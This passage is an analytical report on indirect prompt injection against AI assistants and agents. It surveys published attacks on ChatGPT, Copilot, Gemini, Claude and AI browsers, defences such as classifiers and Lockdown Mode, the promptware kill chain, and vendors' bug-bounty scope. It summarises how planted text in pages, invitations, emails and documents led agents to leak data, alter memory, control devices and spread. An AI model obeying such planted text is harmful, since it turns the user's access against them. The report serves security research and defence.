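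Not all vendors have become more complacent. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode once said that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. The current page omits that reassurance and calls prompt injection a known security risk. Since February 2026, OpenAI has also labelled certain features "Elevated Risk", including internet access for Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that the industry has not fully addressed the risks of some features that use the network.

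Normalization of deviance therefore explains why companies leave known weaknesses in place better than it explains why they miss unknown ones. Willison predicted that coding agents would have a disaster comparable to the Challenger shuttle disaster in 2026, and in August he still hoped to be wrong. A year without one would not refute Rehberger, who argues that a lack of disasters is poor evidence of safety, but this also makes his argument hard to test until something goes badly wrong.

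### What helps against an attack nobody has described

Defenders have made progress. In one of Anthropic's tests without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against its successor, Opus 5. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Most attackers reuse what has worked before, so this progress makes ordinary users considerably safer. Whether it also protects them from new attacks depends on what the models have learned.

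If Ye and colleagues are right that models mostly memorise attacks, improved resistance should extend to new wordings of familiar attacks and weaken as attacks become more unusual. The published results fit that account. The newer models resisted Trajectory Labs' scenarios, which were new to them but belonged to a well-known class, while the stronger version of Shade succeeded against Opus 5. But a model that tracked roles imperfectly might produce the same results, so they don't establish that models mostly memorise.

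Auto mode's classifier examines what the agent is about to do, so it can stop an attack whose wording nobody predicted if it recognises the harmful action. Attackers can word an instruction in countless ways, but many attacks end in the same few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside server.

The best evidence that this generalises comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together,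 the share that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Because the same team wrote both sets, the withheld attacks may not have differed in kind from the shared ones.

The classifier still has to recognise harmful actions, and Willison noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. He also doubted that any version could handle a malicious software package whose instructions looked like an ordinary part of setting up a project. Anthropic describes its detector and classifier as separate layers that an attacker would have to defeat independently. If each missed one attack in ten and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only one in 100. But a new kind of attack may get past both for the same reason, in which case the second layer adds little protection.

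Lockdown Mode instead restricts how ChatGPT can send requests to the outside world, so it does not have to recognise an attack. It limits web browsing, turns off Deep Research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and prevents code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor from using the network. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is meant for people who handle sensitive data, such as executives and security staff.

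Ordinary software enforces these limits with fixed rules. Willison (2026) welcomed this because an attacker might persuade a model to make an exception but can't get around a fixed rule that way. In the invented assistant, closing all three outward channels reduces the number of theft paths from 60 to zero. With those channels closed, a sixth source of untrusted text would add no paths, even if it carried a new kind of attack. Designers therefore don't have to foresee what an attacker will write or where the text will come from.

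Defenders have to know every channel. If they overlook one of the three, 20 paths remain open. OpenAI acknowledges the problem, listing "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and newly discovered techniques among the remaining risks. Looking for overlooked channels is still much less work than predicting every attack, because a product has a finite number of channels and engineers can inspect the code that sends data out.

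Rehberger and Willison recommend the same approach for coding agents, which is to run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment with no access to passwords or personal files) and restrict its network connections. This limits the damage even from an attack that involves no planted instruction. It doesn't make the agent's work trustworthy, since an attacker who can't steal anything may still put a mistake into a program.

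The protection also disables features that users want, which is why OpenAI leaves the setting off by default and says most people do not need it. Users who turn it on can turn it off for a single chat. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it does not automatically disable connected apps, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. It also does not restrict network access in Codex. Willison concluded from the setting's existence that ChatGPT without it does not offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

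## How has discovery changed as products gained new powers?

In early 2023, a typical language-model application could read a web page and answer questions about it. By late 2026, such products could also search a user's files, remember earlier conversations, run programs and operate a browser while the user was logged in to email or a bank. Researchers published attacks soon after most of these abilities appeared. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a model may follow instructions in the text it retrieves, and nearly all of the later attacks exploited this weakness. The new abilities changed how an attacker's text could reach the model and what the model could do after reading it.

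### From launch to first report

Willison's running log of attacks helps to date these findings. So does *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which lists 36 attacks and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Neither record is complete. The table pairs each new ability with an early, well-documented attack on it.

| New ability | Product and launch | Early public attack | Gap |
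|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the page a user has open | Bing Chat, February 2023 | Greshake, by 1 March 2023 | About three weeks |
| Plug-ins | ChatGPT, March 2023 | Rehberger, May 2023 | About two months |
| Connections to private documents | Google Bard, September 2023 | Rehberger and others, November 2023 | About six weeks |
| Lasting memory | ChatGPT, February 2024 | Rehberger, September 2024 | Seven months at most |
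| Operating a computer | Claude, October 2024 | Rehberger, October 2024 | Days |
| Third-party tool servers | Model Context Protocol, November 2024 | Theft of chat history, April 2025 | About five months |
| Running code for developers | Several coding agents | Aim Labs on Cursor, July 2025 | No single launch date |
| AI browsers | Perplexity Comet, July 2025 | Brave, August 2025 | About a month |
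| Desktop agents for office work | Claude Cowork, January 2026 | PromptArmor, January 2026 | Days |

The gaps do not shrink steadily over time, so they are weak evidence that researchers became faster. They are also longer than the time researchers needed, because a finding may stay private for months while the vendor prepares a fix. Aim Labs, for example, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and published it in June.

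Plug-ins let ChatGPT use other companies' services. In May 2023 Rehberger showed that when ChatGPT read a web page through one plug-in, the page could make it fetch a user's email through another and send it out, as Willison recorded at the time. Each plug-in worked correctly, but nothing stopped text retrieved through one from controlling the other. The next month OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users to confirm actions with real consequences.

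Memory let an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. In September 2024 Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that leaked data from later chats. OpenAI had assumed that memory would hold only what the user wanted, and Microsoft assumed the same when it added memory to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains that a shared document could add or delete memories, and that a planted memory could leak passwords the user typed weeks later. Microsoft reported this as fixed in December 2025. In April 2026 its documentation still said that changes to memory were not recorded in the audit log, which would make such tampering hard for a company to trace.

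The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, is a standard for connecting a model to outside tools. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that an agent using GitHub's official server could reveal details of a user's private projects after reading a stranger's comment on a public one. Willison pointed out that this one server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and he did not know the best fix.

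A year later the security firm Tenet announced "agentjacking", which it called a "new class of attack" on coding agents. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, accepts reports from the public by design. Developers trusted Sentry, and agents that fetched its reports through its MCP server also trusted text planted by strangers, treating it as advice on how to fix the error. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that Tenet's attack worked 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Muncaster compares agentjacking to indirect prompt injection, and by the definitions used here it is a form of it.

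Coding agents became a common target because they can run commands and often hold passwords for other systems. They account for seven of the 21 cases that Brodt and colleagues date to 2025 or January 2026. In one, a flaw in GitHub Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) meant that text written by a stranger could cause code to run on a developer's computer. In another, the security firm Trail of Bits got Copilot to add a hidden weakness to a project, and the weakness could pass human review.

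Even a reputable company may plant instructions for agents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending visiting agents text that asked for data from the user's computer and for the agents' own operating instructions. It had sent the text to combat abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

### One leak in product after product

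When a chat product displays a picture from the internet, the request for the picture can leak data. Roman Samoilenko demonstrated this in ChatGPT in April 2023; designers had assumed that displaying an answer was harmless. Researchers have since found the same leak, or a similar one that uses links, in many other products.

| Made public | Product | Finder | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
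| April 2023 | ChatGPT | Roman Samoilenko | Partial fix in December 2023 |
| June 2023 | Bing Chat | Johann Rehberger | Fixed |
| November 2023 | Google Bard | Rehberger and others | Google said it had fixed the flaw |
| December 2023 | Writer.com | Kai Greshake and PromptArmor | Rejected, then apparently fixed |
| August 2024 | Slack AI | PromptArmor | Initially called the behaviour intended |
| October 2024 | Mistral's Le Chat | Academic researchers | Restricted images |
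| December 2024 | xAI's Grok | Rehberger | Closed the reports as "Informational" |
| December 2024 | Claude for iOS | Rehberger | Fixed |
| May 2025 | GitLab Duo | Omer Mayraz, Legit Security | Fixed |
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Labs | Fixed |
| September 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Noma Security | Fixed |
| November 2025 | Google Antigravity | An independent researcher | Called the behaviour intended |
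| January 2026 | Superhuman | PromptArmor | Fixed |

Most of these entries come from Willison's log, which broadly agrees with Rehberger's history of the leak and the list by Brodt and colleagues. Willison's first entry on Bing Chat, from March 2023, concerns an attack that persuaded users to reveal personal details, so the table uses Rehberger's later report about images. Brodt and colleagues date the Agentforce flaw to July 2025, when Salesforce learned of it, although Noma published in September.

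The first products loaded images from any domain. Later ones loaded them only from approved domains, but the approved lists for Bard, Writer.com, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Agentforce and Superhuman each included a domain that an outsider could use. OpenAI instead checked each image address before ChatGPT displayed the image. Willison called this check half-baked because it did not yet cover the iOS app and because he expected a careful attacker to get some data past it.

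The leak can also work through displayed content other than images. According to Rehberger, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and fix the leak, in 2023. Researchers have since found versions of it in at least four other Microsoft features. Aim Labs found the one in the table. Adam Logue found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak company email through the diagrams it draws, as BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* explains. In October 2025, Rehberger reported a leak through a new feature that previews web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had blocked images in the preview but not everything else that a page can load from outside, and it finished fixing the leak in March 2026. The fourth leak was through Copilot Cowork's emails to its own user.

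The number of Copilot products partly explains this. Rehberger cites a count of more than 80 Microsoft products with that name. He found that the list of approved domains varied with the site where Copilot was running, so a fix in one place did not protect the others.

Rehberger prefers a rule that Google and OpenAI have adopted, under which an assistant acting on its own may display or open only public web addresses already in the company's search index. An address that an attacker has just made up to carry someone's data will not be in the index. He warns that small amounts of data can still get out, but thinks the rule prevents large-scale theft.

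### Browsers that act for the user

Ordinary browsers keep websites apart, so a page on one site cannot read the user's email on another. An AI browser's assistant reads pages and acts on them with all the user's logins, so it can carry instructions from one site to another.

The browser maker Brave published two sets of findings about competing browsers in 2025. In August it reported that Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's browser, could obey text in a page that the user had asked it to summarise. In October it showed that Comet also obeyed text in a screenshot that was too faint for the user to see. Perplexity had assumed that a picture supplied by the user contained only what the user meant to show. Another browser, Fellou, did worse because it obeyed text on a page that the user had only asked it to open. The text made Fellou go to the user's email and send out the title of a recent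 message.

Brave concluded that indirect prompt injection was a systemic problem for AI browsers. It reported the flaws to both makers before publishing, but Willison could not tell from its account whether either had fixed them. Brave gains from its rivals' failures, but firms that do not make browsers have since found similar flaws. In August 2026 Zenity Labs demonstrated attacks on several AI browsers. In the attack on Claude in Chrome, the user asked for a summary of an inbox that contained one email prepared by the attacker. The attacker then obtained the contents of the user's Gmail, access to the entire Google Drive, and control of the Slack, X and Claude accounts. Notebookcheck reports that this worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. Zenity named the attacks PleaseFix and their cause Intent Collision, but Greshake and colleagues had described the same cause in 2023.

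Some recent findings about agents don't fit that pattern. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) argues that four pieces of research from about ten days in July 2026 reveal a single flaw: users have given assistants access to their accounts and the power to act, so mistakes that were once embarrassing are now exploitable. In one, Manifold Security found that any other extension installed in the browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that a person had made the click. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking.

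According to Adversa AI, a security company, the others covered ChatGPT's connectors, memory poisoning (planting false or harmful entries in an assistant's memory) and browser extensions. For the connector research, PromptArmor counted how often connectors gain new tools.

In each of these findings, a user's earlier consent was applied to more than the user had agreed to, either because a connector had changed or because software had imitated the user. The findings do not form one attack class by the definition used here, since the unchecked click is an ordinary programming mistake with a standard fix, and PromptArmor measured a growing risk without demonstrating an attack. The shared problem matters more as agents gain access to more accounts, but it would remain even if models never obeyed planted text.

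### Gemini's defences and the ways round them

Until about 2024, most researchers tested features with few defences. Later, they often started from a defence that a vendor had built in response to an earlier report. Google's Gemini is the best-documented example.

Gemini can read a user's calendar, control home devices and open applications on a phone. On 22 February 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security firm SafeBreach, told Google that an attacker could use a calendar invitation to turn these abilities against the user. Anyone can send an invitation, and its title, which Google had assumed was only information, enters Gemini's context when the user asks about the day's events.

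The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web and mobile applications and on Google Assistant, using text planted in invitations, emails and shared documents. Gemini deleted appointments, opened the windows of a flat, switched on a boiler and started a video call that showed the user to the attacker. In some attacks, Gemini acted only after the user's next, unrelated reply, which bypassed a restriction on what planted text could make it do immediately. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risks.

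Google asked for 90 days and gave the work high priority. It began asking users to confirm sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and improved a classifier that filters out planted instructions. It then reran the original attacks and many variations. The researchers lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium once these defences were in place. The work became public in August 2025.

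SafeBreach reported a bypass of Google's defence on 17 August. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the defence stopped the old delayed attack every time the firm tried it. By trial and error, the firm inferred that Gemini now compared a proposed action with its own last question and the user's answer. This check relied on the user having understood the question, and SafeBreach found ways to make the question the user perceived differ from the one the safeguard used.

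The planted text now arrived in a phone notification, which anyone able to message the user could send. SafeBreach reproduced nearly all the earlier effects, including opening windows and starting video calls. It could also change Gemini's long-term memory and schedule recurring tasks, neither of which the first project had managed. Gemini could even attribute an attacker's message to one of the user's real contacts. Google confirmed on 14 November, 89 days after the report, that an updated classifier stopped the attacks. SafeBreach published on 3 June 2026.

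Other teams were also finding ways to attack Gemini. Brodt and colleagues list a December 2025 attack called GeminiJack, in which sharing a document or an invitation was enough to extract company data from Gemini Enterprise. Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that in January 2026 the security firm Miggo got past Gemini's defences, again with calendar invitations, this time to obtain summaries of private meetings. Dataconomy reports that Google added further mitigations and that Miggo's researchers argued defences should examine a request's context as well as its wording.

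After Google's first repair, an attacker who copied the published method would have failed. But each defence relied on its own assumption, which gave the next researcher a starting point.

### A document that copies its own instructions

Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that attacks would spread from one assistant to another. An early research version of such an attack, Morris II, appeared in March 2024. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, describes it as the first worm designed for connected generative AI applications. Morris II spread between email assistants by getting each one to include the attacker's text in its outgoing mail.

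Måløy's Word attack, published on 28 July 2026, applied the idea to a widely used office product. Word removes colour and font size before passing a source document to Copilot, so Copilot can read text that the user cannot see. Once Copilot copied the hidden text into a new report, that report also became a source of infection, and the attack continued after Måløy removed the original file. iTnews adds that the user does not have to attach the infected document, because Copilot may find it while searching the user's stored files.

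The text spreads more slowly than the word "worm" suggests. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, it does not spread on its own, and somebody has to use Copilot to draft or edit with an infected file each time. It might spread widely if a department passes a document around, but the chain would end if nobody reused the file. The potential reach is still large, since Microsoft reports more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, and two attempted fixes did not stop reworded versions.

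Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, called the hidden text Måløy described the first he had seen that deliberately copied itself. Brodt and colleagues had already listed several self-copying attacks, including Morris II and one that moved between coding assistants through shared code. Måløy's description, "one of the first" in a mainstream office suite, is therefore safer. The predicted attack took nearly three and a half years to appear in such a product, partly because it could not spread through a company's documents until an assistant could both read and write them.

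Måløy found two other Copilot flaws in 2026, each involving a different ability. A web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary, and an outsider's email could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times or put internal material into a reply.

### Attacks as campaigns

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" is now a misleading name for attacks like these, because planting the text is only the beginning. They propose the term promptware for text, images or sound that make a language-model application behave like malicious software. They describe such an attack as a kill chain, a term that security specialists use for the stages of an intrusion:

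- **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the model's context.
- **Privilege escalation:** the text overcomes the model's training or instructions to refuse.
- **Reconnaissance:** the model finds out what the application can reach.
- **Persistence:** the instructions survive for later use, for example in memory.
- **Command and control:** the application keeps fetching new orders from the attacker.
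- **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other applications, devices or people.
- **Actions on objective:** the application steals data, spends money or does other harm.

An attack need not include every stage, and none of the 36 cases includes more than five. Brodt and colleagues find that attacks have come to include more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more, compared with seven of 12 from 2024 (58%) and 15 of 21 from 2025 and January 2026 (71%). These figures add up to 22 cases, but the paper's abstract gives 21.

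This is thin evidence for a trend. The three cases from 2023 are too few to show what was possible that year, and two more long attacks in 2024 would have put that year ahead of the next period. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and elaborate attacks are more likely to become prominent. They define persistence broadly too, counting an email or document that merely stays where the assistant may find it again. If that did not count as persistence, the number of cases with four or more stages would fall from 22 to 17, with five of 12 in 2024 and 12 of 21 afterwards.

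The paper also presents one case as more alarming than it was. It describes the transfer of $47,000 from an AI agent called Freysa in November 2024 as the first real financial harm from promptware. But Freysa was a public game in which people paid for chances to talk the agent into releasing the prize money.

The later stages also had precedents. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated lasting infection, remote control and spread by email on a synthetic application they had built. Brodt and colleagues credit that work with only three stages because they count what it achieved against real products. Remote control of a commercial assistant followed in October 2024, when Rehberger used ChatGPT's memory to make it repeatedly fetch new instructions. The longer attacks therefore reflect a change in the products, which gained the tools and memory that the 2023 researchers had to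 build themselves.

The framework is more useful as advice to defenders. If a company cannot reliably keep planted text out of a model's context, it may still be able to stop that text from entering memory, reaching another user or making the model fetch further instructions.

### More finders and more reports

Individuals and academics made most of the early discoveries. In the table of image and link leaks, they were the only finders in six of the eight cases from 2023 and 2024. Security firms found four of the five from 2025 and 2026. Many of these firms, such as Noma, Zenity and Tenet, specialise in protecting AI agents, a business that hardly existed when Goodside posted his examples. Some finders changed roles as the field grew. Greshake, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on indirect injection, worked with PromptArmor on the Writer.com flaw later that year. Criminals are now developing tools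 for indirect prompt injection too, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

Individuals still find serious flaws in major products, as Rehberger, Måløy and Ayush Paul did in 2025 or 2026, and AI may help them compete with larger teams. When Microsoft's preview feature blocked images from loading, Rehberger asked Copilot to look for other ways to load outside material, and it found one that the filter had missed. In both this case and Varonis's questioning of Copilot, a person still chose the target and recognised what the answer meant.

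A rise in reports is hard to interpret because more people are looking. The cases listed by Brodt and colleagues increased from 3 in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 21 in the following 13 months. There were also more products, with more features in each. Eight of those 21 cases fall in August 2025, the month of the main security conferences and of Rehberger's daily series, so publicity also affects the dates. Over roughly the same years, newer models became better at resisting known attacks. The same counts could come from weaker products or from a closer search of stronger ones.

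Records can also differ on which products a flaw affected. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, attributes the Varonis flaw to both Copilot Personal and Microsoft 365 Copilot. UNU's account limits it to the consumer product. Someone counting flaws in workplace software would get a different total from each source.

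Repeated failures in one product are more informative than any count of reported attacks, which depends on how many people are looking. If researchers defeat a vendor's fix by rewording the same attack, or find the same leak in the next feature, the vendor has not corrected the underlying assumption. Researchers have found such repeated failures in Word, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

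## Which flaws do vendors accept as vulnerabilities?

A researcher with a working attack on an AI product has to persuade the vendor that it is a vulnerability. Many vendors publish rules for this as part of a vulnerability disclosure programme, which explains how outsiders can report flaws, or a bug bounty, which also pays them for valid reports. The rules usually include a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw the vendor will consider. An attack outside the scope may still be harmful, but the vendor has not promised to investigate it or pay the researcher.

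Vendors usually accept flaws that expose private data or give an attacker unauthorised access, and usually exclude jailbreaks and false answers. Several of the largest vendors now accept prompt injection if the researcher can show that it harms another user.

### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's policy on its own site, in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

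Of the vendors studied, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% accepted reports without paying for them. The remaining 21 gave only a contact address or a similar channel. Only 48 (18%) of all the vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The researchers used keyword searches to collect what those 48 policies said about AI, and divided the text into 422 short passages. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages to check that they understood the categories the same way. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.816. One researcher then labelled the rest. The table shows how often the policies placed some of the main types of flaw in or out of scope.

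| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false answers presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small for a sample of 264 vendors because most policies do not mention such flaws. A vendor may still accept them under its general rules. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does not mention AI flaws in its policy but has patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

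Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors):** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.
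- **Silent (115 vendors):** They accept reports but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors):** Only seven of these explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no reporting channel for any kind of flaw, so "restrictive" is a misleading name for most of the group.

Only 33 bug bounty programs published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same reward scale as for other flaws. Nine offered more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. No vendor offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious kind of ordinary flaw.

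Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The gap is partly due to the incident database, which relies heavily on news coverage. A bug bounty may also be the wrong way to deal with a biased answer, and the researchers recommend only that vendors track these problems.

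The study concludes that vendors' policy updates lagged behind research and real incidents. Some of the dates behind this conclusion look doubtful. For example, the study reports that the software company Asana began accepting prompt injection as a vulnerability in 2020, two years before Willison coined the term. The study also could not cover private bounties or vendors' internal testing, and a written policy is only a rough guide to how a vendor handles a report.

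### What four large vendors accept now

The study's policy data end in August 2025. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all changed their terms since then.

OpenAI has changed its position most. Its earlier policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, held that model security issues did not suit a bug bounty. In March 2026 it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not meet its definition of a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text can make a victim's agent leak sensitive data or do something harmful at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), open from April to June, offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that worked on all five of its biological safety questions.

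Google launched a separate reward programme for AI products in October 2025. The programme combined payments for abuse and security problems in one table, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the top reward at $30,000 and reports that Google admitted the scope of its AI rewards had not always been clear. Longpre and colleagues found that Google now divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them. It sends the fourth, attacks that only produce forbidden content, to other channels.

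Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker gains. Under its severity guide, an attack that steals another user's data is "critical" if it requires no action by the victim and "important" if it requires a click. Getting a product to reveal its developer's standing instructions does not count as a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer assistant, excludes prompt injection that affects only the attacker.

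The label on a report can affect what Microsoft pays. Microsoft classes prompt injection as inference manipulation, which earns at most $8,000. The same programme pays up to $12,000 for information disclosure and $30,000 for code injection, and a report that fits several categories earns the highest award. A researcher who has stolen data through prompt injection therefore has good reason to describe the attack as information disclosure.

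In December 2025 Microsoft (2025) brought all its online services into the scope of its bug bounty by default, including new ones from the day of release. This matters for AI products because researchers often publish attacks on new features within weeks. However, the dedicated bounty for its workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ran for only a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event. Microsoft excluded insecure agents that users had built and flaws that it could address by changing the documentation.

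Anthropic replaced its disclosure programme in May 2026 with a public bug bounty that covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. The bounty excludes problems with a model's content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, which researchers can report by email. The terms do not mention prompt injection, so a researcher who finds a case of it has to show that it is a flaw in the software and not just a bad response from the model.

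Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* separately pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a wide range of questions about biological threats. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, Anthropic opened another channel, for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5. This channel pays nothing but doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement.

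Published totals show little about how much vendors spend on AI flaws. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, but that total covers all its products. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025. Ten months earlier, it had reported paying more than $50,000 for flaws in generative AI, although the two figures may not cover the same bug reports.

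### Why vendors exclude some reports

Piao and colleagues collected vendors' reasons for excluding some flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said the flaws were hard to reproduce. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not fix the problem directly.

The first reason makes sense for many prompt injections. If a user types text that makes a chat assistant ignore its instructions, and nobody else's data or account is involved, there may be nothing to fix. Two Google employees, Brown and Jaycox (2024), apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, because jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session. But a jailbreak can also harm people who don't use the product, such as the victims of a weapon built with a model's answer, and a test based on harm to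 other users would miss that danger. OpenAI and Anthropic partly make up for this with separate jailbreak bounties.

"Expected behaviour" is a weaker reason for rejecting a report, because the vendor decides what counts as expected. Google and Slack each described a data leak in one of their products as intended when researchers first reported it. In other cases the user has knowingly accepted a risk. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and Anthropic's bounty terms make the user responsible if another program then runs one of those files. This is reasonable if the user understands what the mode allows, but attacks often succeed because users don't understand what they have allowed.

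Staff who check reports can have trouble reproducing an attack, because a model can respond differently to the same text and the vendor may have changed the model since the researcher tested it. Brown and Jaycox explain that when Google's staff cannot reproduce a problem, they do not know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred tries.

OpenAI's 50% threshold gives staff a clear test, but it measures danger poorly. An attack that works one time in ten would fall below the threshold, yet it could still succeed against about 100 of every 1,000 users who received it. OpenAI may consider problems outside its listed categories case by case, so such an attack might still be accepted.

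Vendors also worry about paying repeatedly for the same discovery. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but Brown and Jaycox point out that a model may have unlimited jailbreaks and that it is hard to decide which are duplicates. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Microsoft usually pays nothing for a pattern of flaws if it is already working on a broad fix.

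These rules stop researchers from collecting a reward for every rewording of an attack, but they also give researchers little reason to look for an attack class. A researcher who shows that ten flaws in one product have the same cause may earn no more than someone who reports a single flaw, even though the broader finding would be more useful to the vendor and probably takes longer to establish.

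The AI reports that Google receives are about as good as its vulnerability reports in general. In the first year that Google offered rewards for generative AI reports, it received more than 140, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, which was similar to the rate across its whole reward programme. The rules excluded jailbreaks, so this rate is weak evidence of how useful jailbreak reports would be.

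### Are AI flaws a special kind of vulnerability?

Vendors' policies reflect a disagreement about whether AI flaws need separate rules. One view is that only the effect matters, so if an attacker can read another user's email, the vendor should accept the report whether the cause is SQL injection or prompt injection. The policies that Piao and colleagues studied give this view some support. Vendors placed in scope 91% of the AI flaws that they defined by the security property violated, such as control over who can read data.

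Piao and colleagues also suggest that most vendors hold this view, since 82% (216 vendors) have no rules specific to AI. This is weak evidence, because 96 of those vendors have no reporting channel at all, and it is hard to infer a company's view of AI flaws when it has published no policy on any flaw.

The opposing view is that vendors need a different process because they cannot patch a model's behaviour as they patch code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that flaws in machine learning are often fundamentally different from software flaws because data, not a programmer's logic, shapes a model. These flaws can be hard to pinpoint but easy to exploit. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction for products in general. A security vulnerability needs a fix, but abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", which Google would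 rather protect against large-scale misuse than remove. A separate channel can also route reports to the people who train the model, who may be the only ones able to change its behaviour.

Vendors can often satisfy both views when the flaw is in an application. Superhuman and Salesforce could not make their models reliably ignore planted text, but they could close the routes in the surrounding software through which data had leaked. Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word is harder to fix. It altered the figures in a business document, which is clearly harmful, but Microsoft's attempted fixes did not stop reworded versions of the attack. Judging flaws by their effect is a good way to decide which reports to accept, but it doesn't help a vendor decide how to repair the flaw or when to end the embargo.

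The lack of a direct fix is a poor reason to refuse a report, since an unfixable flaw may be more dangerous than a fixable one. Under its draft severity scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating if no remedy is likely soon. The initial rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could discover it.

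Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty program that covers other companies' AI products, pays for flaws in both applications and models. Its *Program Scope* classifies prompt injection as an application flaw if it lets an attacker read, change or run something without permission. Flaws that affect only the model's output go into a separate category for models, and 0DIN assesses the two categories differently.

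### When one flaw affects many vendors

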